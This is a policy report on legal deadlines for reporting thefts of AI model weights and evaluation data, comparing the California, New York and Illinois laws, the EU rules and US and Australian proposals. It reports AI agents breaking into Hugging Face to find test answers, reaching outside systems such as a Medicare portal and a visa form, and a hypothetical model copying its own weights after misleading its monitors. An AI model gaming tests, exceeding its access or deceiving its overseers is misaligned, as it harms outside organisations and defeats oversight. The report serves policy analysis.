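# Deadlines for reporting breaches of AI model weights and evaluation data to authorities

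## What a breach report is for, and how a breach unfolds

A breach report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after someone gains unauthorized access to its systems or data. Banks and hospitals have long had to file such notices when personal records leak. Lawmakers now want something similar from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the assets these companies hold could matter to governments as well as to shareholders. Any such rule must specify the trigger (the event that creates the duty to report), the start of the clock (the moment from which the deadline counts), the length of the deadline and the recipient. Whether the rule makes sense depends on what the authority can still do when the notice arrives and how much time has already passed.

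### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and that make it work. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes of storage. They cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose five-level scale of weight security has become a common yardstick, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for a finished model to produce about 750 words. These figures are now old, but the gap between them explains why someone would steal weights. To use them, a thief would also need only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the weights.

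Theft of model weights is harder to notice and to reverse than theft of AI chips. The owner of stolen chips can see that they are missing, and if the police recover them, the thief no longer has them. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and the developer's service runs as before. The thief can also make more copies within hours, so recovering one doesn't show that the others are gone.

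The developer also loses its means of control. Much of what keeps a paying customer from misusing a model runs on the developer's own servers: filters on requests, monitoring for suspicious patterns, the power to close an account. A thief who runs the weights elsewhere never touches those servers. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests does travel with the copy, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. RAND calls abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" eminently feasible at that point. (If the developer has already published the weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to guard, and RAND leaves such models out of its study.)

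Evaluation data, a less obvious target, consists of the test questions, answer keys, transcripts and results that developers use to measure what a model can do and how safe it is. A model that has seen the answers can pass a test without the ability or restraint the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and data, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder was a group of OpenAI's AI agents, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching the datasets for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym.

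Insider access is permission to reach model weights or evaluation data that employees and contractors hold, and that former employees sometimes keep. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked about vetting and monitoring of staff in privileged roles, and how many Chinese nationals had "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets". The word "indirect" matters because most work with a model does not require reading out the whole weights file. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded machines and let staff use them through interfaces that resist copying.

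Know-how is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the techniques behind a model are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. These techniques are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer who changes employer may take some of this knowledge along without copying any files, and a rule that covers only "unauthorised access" to data would probably not apply.

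### What an authority can do with a warning

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, sets out the powers that a US agency would want after receiving a notice: to coordinate emergency containment, to get enough access to investigate the cause, and to require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to fix the weakness it found. Ortega was writing about harm from publicly deployed AI systems, but the same powers carry over to theft. When weights are stolen, an agency could use them in five ways, some of which lose value with delay much faster than others.

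Seizing or freezing the server that receives the stolen data is most useful while the data is still being transferred. Terabytes take time to move, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender. An authority that learns of the breach in time may be able to get the hosting company to disconnect the server. Once the thief has made a second copy elsewhere, seizing the server yields little more than evidence, so a report's value for this purpose drops within hours.

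Warning others is nearly as urgent when the intruder has taken passwords or access keys. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, including the coding software company Cursor, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. According to Inc. Russia, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, and someone who had obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks then published a malicious software extension under stolen credentials. Cursor warned its own customers on 30 October and blocked the last of the activity on 1 November. Fireworks published its detailed statement on 9 November, too late to be useful to anyone relying on it to change their keys.

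A warning about an intruder's habits stays useful for longer, because other developers can search their old records for the same signs. Authorities already issue such warnings. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) told developers that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies capability without taking the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Developers had also begun to share what they knew about distillation, and The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes proposals in Congress for a government-backed sharing centre.

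Investigators tracing an intruder want to start early because rented servers go offline and hosting companies delete their logs, often within days or weeks. But working out who was behind an operation can take many months, and a late report still helps with that.

The remaining two uses keep their value for months. If a stolen model is good at finding software flaws, agencies can speed up software repairs at power grids and hospitals. They need to know about the theft because the developer's own monitoring will never show the model's misuse. That knowledge stays useful until anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Assessing a foreign programme may take even longer. When a rival laboratory suddenly makes rapid progress, a government wants to know whether the laboratory did the research itself, distilled someone else's model or is running a copy, because the answer affects forecasts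 of what the laboratory will achieve next.

So when a report arrives half a year late, the server and the live passwords are gone, but a good part of the rest is still useful. This is a reason to require companies to report old breaches as well as recent ones. It also means a very short deadline is worth the burden mainly when the company caught the intruder quickly.

### Five dates

A breach that ends in a report has five dates. The table gives them in their usual order, with an invented theft as illustration.

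| Date | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First access | An intruder gets in, or an insider goes beyond their permission | 1 March |
| Exfiltration | The intruder copies data out of the systems where it belongs | 10 March |
| Detection | The company notices that something is wrong | 1 September |
| Confirmation | Investigators establish what the intruder took | 20 September |
| Notice | The company reports to the authority | 23 September |

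The time from first access to detection is the dwell time, here 184 days. What matters most to the authority is how long the thief has had the weights when the notice arrives, and that interval is a sum of three parts:

(detection − exfiltration) + (start of the clock − detection) + (notice − start of the clock)

If the law gives a company 72 hours from confirmation to report a breach, the total is 197 days (175 before detection, 19 from detection to confirmation, and 3 to report). Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would bring the notice forward by two days, while keeping it at 72 hours but counting from detection would bring it forward by 19. Neither change would shorten the 175 days when nobody at the company knew about the breach, because both affect only the time after detection.

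A company may, however, notice the intruder while the copying is still under way. Nearly all of the delay then falls between detection and report, so hours matter. One company's report can also help another detect a breach sooner. If the same intruder has entered three developers' systems and the first developer reports promptly, the other two may find the intrusion months earlier than they otherwise would have, or find one they would have missed. This is the only way a reporting deadline can shorten the time a breach goes undetected, and it requires the authority to pass the warning on.

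The Fireworks case shows the gap between detecting a breach and confirming what it reached. The company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It began telling customers the next day, and initially said it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). When it issued its first public bulletin on 9 October, it had confirmed access to secrets (keys and passwords) but had seen no sign of a leak of model data (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Fireworks did not say until 9 November, 34 days after detection, that the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

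Fireworks' customer Notion, which makes workplace software, learned the extent of the breach in stages. On 2 November the developers believed that the intruder had reached only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and on 8 November the list of compromised data was final. These dates come from UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

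This sequence shows no sign of bad faith, and it illustrates the choice lawmakers face. If the law had required a report within a day or two of detection, the authority would have received one in the first half of October, but it would have been wrong about the models. If the deadline had been counted only from when the company was sure that model data was involved, the report could have been correct but a month later.

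### How much weight theft the public knows about

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat and the ranking member of the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of distillation, but the public knows of few cases in which malicious actors stole weights.

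Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked beyond recall, a Meta model in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks were discovered because the files appeared online. The Fireworks breach involved unfinished models belonging to a hosting company's customers, which are less valuable than a frontier developer's most advanced models.

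A short list of publicly known thefts is good evidence that few have occurred only if detection and disclosure are both likely. Let *d* be the chance that a developer detects a given theft, and *r* the chance that a detected theft becomes public. If there have been *n* independent thefts, the chance that the public has heard of none is (1 − *dr*)ⁿ. With *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, figures chosen only for illustration, the chance that the public has heard of none of three thefts is 73 per cent. If *d* and *r* are both 0.9, it is below one per cent. There are reasons to doubt that either detection or disclosure is likely.

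The crimes that companies notice tend to have obvious effects. Fireworks' intruders belonged to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites Google's finding that the fraudulent charges can pass $100,000 in a day, which alerts the victim when the bill arrives. Copying a file produces no such charges, and the thieves with the most reason to want frontier weights are also among the most skilled. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that this may deter criminals but not a sophisticated operation backed by a state.

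Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report rests on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. But Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August risk report, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It said that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. RAND's levels rate how well a company can keep attackers out, which is not quite the same as noticing those who get in, but a company that is weak at keeping them out is unlikely to be excellent at noticing them.

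Disclosure is also uncertain. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 found that AI developers have no broad duty in the US to publicly disclose dangerous events that have not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose cyber incidents they judge material to investors, and state breach laws cover certain kinds of personal information but not model weights, so much depends on companies choosing to disclose. The Next Web observed that when AI models from several developers broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, every incident known by early August had been disclosed by a company involved, and regulators had caught none of them. The April letters from the Senate had asked the nine companies whether they had any policies to notify the government if they detected security threats, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

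A legal duty to report affects a confidential version of *r*, since an authority may learn of a theft that the public never hears about. The duty has little effect on *d*.

Some evidence suggests that few thefts have occurred. Terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed. The six firms in the September warning also distilled American models on a large scale, which would be a strange use of money if they already had the weights. But the distillation is very weak evidence about intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for their own use and have good reason not to share it with companies whose products anyone can inspect.

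## The deadlines that apply to frontier developers today

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report safety incidents. As of December 2026, only California's is in force; New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act contains a general duty to report, and a voluntary code adds fixed deadlines. The White House has demanded reports but has not named a penalty, and Australia has announced a law but not yet introduced it in parliament. All three state laws require developers to report a theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They therefore don't cover the theft that worries governments most, in which a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model and keeps it.

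### California

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report, but only large ones face a fine if they don't.

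The duty attaches to a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

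The company has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Suppose intruders copy a model in March, the company finds out in April, and in November someone uses the stolen copy to help injure a stranger. The critical safety incident doesn't occur until November, so by then the company has known about the theft for seven months without having to report it to the state. Even in November, it may not have to report unless it learns that its stolen model was involved. Evidence of that would have to come from outside the company, for example from a police investigation.

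SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline, which has the same gap. When a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this deadline applies to stolen weights only once they have injured one person and put another in imminent danger. A court might read the clause more broadly, and a company that feared an attack would be foolish to delay reporting, but the wording does not clearly require it to report before anyone is injured.

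The other headings that might cover a harmless theft depend on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. A frontier model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property, although a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage or loss. The weights of a leading model might well be worth a billion dollars, but when a human spy copies them, no frontier model has done any of the three things. An AI agent that stole a rival's weights on its own initiative would fit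 the wording better, although a lawyer would still have to argue that the victim had lost property it continues to hold.

The clause about deception produces an odd result when nobody is hurt. A developer may have to report the incident if a model deceives it in order to copy out the model's own weights, but does not have to report it if an employee uses deception to copy the same file.

The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also covers a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps to identify which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It does not expand what the company must report.

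A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The company may amend the report later but does not have to. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. For comparison, RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million.

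Two other provisions of SB 53 limit what a large developer can do after an undisclosed theft of weights. The developer must publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents, and it faces the same penalty if it does not follow that framework. A company whose framework promises to tell the government about any theft of weights would therefore be legally required to do so. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Under this rule, a company can stay silent about a theft, but it takes a legal risk if it keeps assuring the public that its weights are safe.

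The injury condition is hard to change without new legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for the definition of an incident. A governor's executive order, such as N-9-26, directs state agencies and does not amend a statute.

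### New York

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that could have covered a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this version's "safety incidents" included theft of the weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

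Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 together with an agreement to rewrite it. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed and replaced the original article. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) now has the same wording as California's law on the theft of weights, including the condition about death or bodily injury, so theft that causes neither does not count. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* correctly describes the two states' definitions as identical, but also attributes to RAISE a requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase from the repealed version that is not in the current definition.

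New York's deadline differs from California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Reasonable belief normally comes first, often by weeks, because a company can have strong grounds for suspicion long before its investigators finish. A regulator would presumably count from whichever came first, since otherwise the reasonable-belief clause would have no effect. But because the two are joined by "or", a company that had waited for a formal determination could argue that it was allowed to count from then.

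The reasonable-belief standard requires less proof, but the company must still have reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer is certain that its weights have been taken but has no reason to think that anyone has been injured, it does not meet that standard and the 72-hour period does not begin. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's and has the same gap.

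Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may choose to pass them to other government bodies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, which probably includes every widely sold model. It exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

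The act also gives the new office power to make rules, which could matter more than the penalties. The New York State Assembly's text allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. The office might use that power to require developers to report thefts in which nobody was hurt. A developer could object that the legislature removed that duty when it rewrote the act, and it isn't clear who would win. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

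### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois closely copied the other two states' definitions and thresholds, including the injury condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similarity as a sign that the states are settling on a common model.

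Section 15(c) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Illinois left out New York's alternative starting point, the company's own determination, so the argument over "or" does not arise. The developer must file with both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency). Imminent danger again shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The maximum penalties match New York's, and again only large developers face them.

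Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state. The audits start in 2028 and cover compliance with Section 10, which deals with the safety framework and public transparency, but not Section 15, which contains the duty to report incidents. Auditors will examine how a company's framework handles critical safety incidents and might find an unreported one, but they are not required to search for thefts.

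### The European Union

The European rules have two parts, and only the first, Article 55 of the AI Act, is law. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

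It is also unclear whether a silent theft of weights is a serious incident. The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include theft of weights. One could argue that a company has suffered serious harm to property if a rival now has its most valuable asset. This argument faces fewer obstacles than the equivalent argument in California, because the European definition has no billion-dollar minimum.

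The second layer is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies may sign or not. Its safety and security chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model is involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of the model's weights;
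- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and for serious harm to property or the environment.

A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm or breach is enough. Of the texts here with a fixed deadline, only the code lists the theft of weights without requiring an injury. It also sets an earlier deadline for reporting a theft than for reporting a death, which makes sense because a warning about a theft quickly loses its value, while an inquiry into a death can usually start a little later and still succeed.

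The code uses staged reporting, meaning a short early report followed by fuller ones. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The American state laws allow companies to amend their reports but don't require it. Fireworks AI took 34 days to work out that its October breach had reached customers' unfinished models. It could have complied with a state law by filing one early, mistaken report, while the code would have required it to correct the mistake.

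Signing the code is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores it risks enforcement action by the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Missing a deadline under the code is not in itself an offence, but signatories rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would have to defend its delay some other way. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories in 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it has only the text of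 Article 55 to go by.

The act also generally excludes research and development on a model before the company places it on the market. A developer's strongest model, which thieves may want most, often spends months in internal use before release. Signatories to the code are expected to manage risks over a model's whole life, but whether Article 55 itself covers the theft of an unreleased model is open to dispute.

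### Washington's demand and Australia's plan

The two most recent interventions were prompted by misbehaving AI agents, not stolen weights. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how, between May and September 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were training or testing reached the real systems of outside organisations. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of the 20.

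On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, told Axios that AI companies must immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and remedy them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

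Such a statement probably has no legal force by itself. In American law, a company's duty to report normally comes from a statute, an agency regulation issued under a statute, or a contract, and a statement to a news outlet is none of these. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required developers to report to the government, including on how they protected their weights, but it invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, has talked as though the binding rule were still to come. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that in an interview on 17 October he gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.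 The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it started work on 16 October, so the recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027, whether one counts from that day or from the task force's creation.

A company might still hesitate to ignore the demand, with good reason. The administration buys AI systems, controls the export of the chips they run on, and has its own investigators. Several leading developers had also signed a White House accord in late September, which Trump called "morally binding". But if a company didn't comply, a prosecutor would have trouble finding an offence to charge.

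State law might make the demand more than that. All three states let a company meet its state reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. A written federal procedure could qualify, although in Illinois it would also have to require independent audits.

Australia's announcement followed a similar incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare statistics portal and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notifying the government was voluntary at the time.

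Developers in Australia do not yet have an AI-specific reporting deadline. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he promised mandatory reporting and a new regulator able to impose "significant penalties", under a bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government has not said what the time limit would be. The recommendation gives misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents as examples, but the list is open-ended and could include stolen weights. The wider package, described in White's *Australia rolls out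 new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, includes security controls during both development and deployment.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must report | Does theft of weights count? | Clock and deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, above 10²⁶ operations | Only if death or bodily injury results | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
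| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Only if death or bodily injury results | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As California | Only if death or bodily injury results | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
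| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk, by default above 10²⁵ operations | Unclear without further harm | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories | Yes | 5 days from awareness, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report | As Article 55 | None of its own; a breach weakens the defence under Article 55 |
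| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | AI companies | Apparently, as a security incident involving a model | Immediately | Federal government | None stated |
| Australia's plan, 10 November 2026 | AI companies, still to be defined | Undecided | Undecided | Government; a new regulator is to enforce the rules | "Significant penalties", undecided |

### A silent copy, discovered on a Monday

The table below shows how the rules apply to a hypothetical American developer that has revenue above $500 million, sells its model in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its security team establishes that someone copied the model's weights the previous autumn. In the middle column, nobody is known to have been hurt. In the last column, the company also learns that morning that the stolen copy has already led to an injury.

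| Rule | No one hurt | Injury known the same morning |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Tuesday 26 January |
| New York | No report | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | No report | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| EU code | Saturday 16 January | Saturday 16 January |
| White House statement | Immediately, with no stated penalty | Immediately, with no stated penalty |
| Australia | No rule yet | No rule yet |

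In the silent case, an American company's only commitment with a deadline is to report the theft to an EU office in Brussels. None of the three state laws requires it to tell authorities in California, New York or Illinois. The federal government learns of the theft from the company only if the company follows the task force's statement or chooses to call the FBI for its own reasons. Laws unrelated to AI might also apply. A publicly listed company, for instance, may have to tell its investors.

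A careful company would treat the Saturday as the deadline. EU law generally moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, but it's uncertain whether that rule applies to a voluntary code. If the company files on the Saturday, its first update is due by 13 February. After that, the code is hard to apply to this kind of theft, because the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and nobody can say when the theft of a file is resolved. The thief may have made more copies. The company could fix the vulnerability and declare the matter resolved, or keep sending updates every four weeks for as long as the model is worth stealing. The AI Office would probably prefer the first option, with a promise to report any sign that the stolen copy is in use.

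If the company had refused to sign the code, as Meta did, it would have no fixed reporting deadline anywhere. It would have to decide whether the theft was a serious incident under Article 55, and its lawyers could reasonably argue that it wasn't.

The result also depends on what the security team knows on the Monday. Suppose it has found only an unexplained transfer in October of several terabytes to an unknown server, and needs three weeks to confirm that the file was the model. Under the code, the company would be unwise to wait for confirmation, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period and few other files are that large. In New York and Illinois, the same suspicion would start the period only if the company also had grounds to believe that someone had been injured.

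The reporting duty also depends on who made the copy. Suppose the investigators find that the developer's own model did, after misleading the staff who were monitoring the model. If the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, as it very likely would, all three state laws apply even if no one is injured. The company must then report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, and to California by 26 January.

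## Which events should be reported, and what starts the clock

The three American state laws require a report only after a stolen model has injured someone. A legislature could instead require one when a company confirms that data has left its systems, confirms a break-in, suspects a break-in, or avoids one only by luck. With an earlier trigger, authorities learn of breaches sooner, but more of the reports will be false alarms.

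### Five possible triggers

The invented theft of 1 March shows how far apart these triggers lie. The table adds a few events to it.

| Trigger | What happens in the invented theft | When the duty arises |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | A criminal uses the stolen copy in an attack that injures people | 15 February of the next year |
| Exfiltration is confirmed | Investigators establish that the intruder copied the weights | 20 September |
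| Unauthorised access is confirmed | Investigators establish that the intruder was on a machine holding the weights | 4 September |
| Access is suspected | An alarm shows a login that nobody can explain | 1 September |
| Near miss | An engineer finds that a key to the weights has been on a public web page for a week, apparently unused | 20 February, before the theft |

If the law requires a report only after harm occurs, the authority receives few reports, and nearly all of them matter. It learns from them that someone is misusing the model, which it could not have learned from an earlier report. But by then the thief has had the weights for eleven months, and the police probably know about the attack already. If a thief causes no visible harm, the authority never learns of the theft.

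When a company reports confirmed exfiltration, the authority learns exactly what was taken, so agencies can start preparing for misuse. But some companies will never be able to confirm exfiltration, because investigators work from records of what left the network, and an intruder may have deleted those records or the company may not have kept them. Under this trigger, companies with worse records would therefore have less to report.

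Requiring a report once access is confirmed avoids that problem, because anyone who could read the weights could have copied them, and the company doesn't have to prove that they did. The authority may even learn of the breach while the copying is still going on. It will also receive reports of some harmless events, such as an employee opening a folder that someone forgot to lock. Defining access to the weights is harder. A company that has confirmed only the loss of keys and passwords, as Fireworks AI had at first, could truthfully say that it knew of no access to weights.

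If the clock starts when a company suspects a breach, the authority learns of a real theft as early as possible but gets very little detail. The company may have only a time and the address of an unfamiliar server, though that can be enough to match the case with one at another developer. This trigger also produces many false alarms.

A near-miss report concerns a theft that did not happen. It can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, and other developers may have the same weakness. But near misses are hard to define. Every software flaw that a company repairs could have let somebody in, so a reporting rule without a limit would cover most of a security team's routine work.

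These triggers specify both what must have happened and how sure the company must be, which a legislature can decide separately. The EU's code of practice requires a serious event, exfiltration, but a reasonable suspicion of it is enough. A law could instead require certainty about a minor event. Comparing the American bills on both points makes much of their disagreement clearer.

### Four bills in Congress

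Congress had passed none of the bills described here by the end of November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the state laws' list of critical safety incidents but removes the injury condition from the entry on weights. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts, as does modifying or exfiltrating them. Loss of control of a model also counts without any injury. The developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

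Removing the condition also fixes the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft itself is the incident, so a company that learns a terrorist group has its weights must call the police within a day if the theft puts lives in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that reported a theft 100 days late could owe $100 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million for a single violation.

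Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925. They are now rewriting it, mainly because of a dispute over state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a version that would preserve more protective state laws, but that the full text was not yet out. The new version could also change the definition of an incident.

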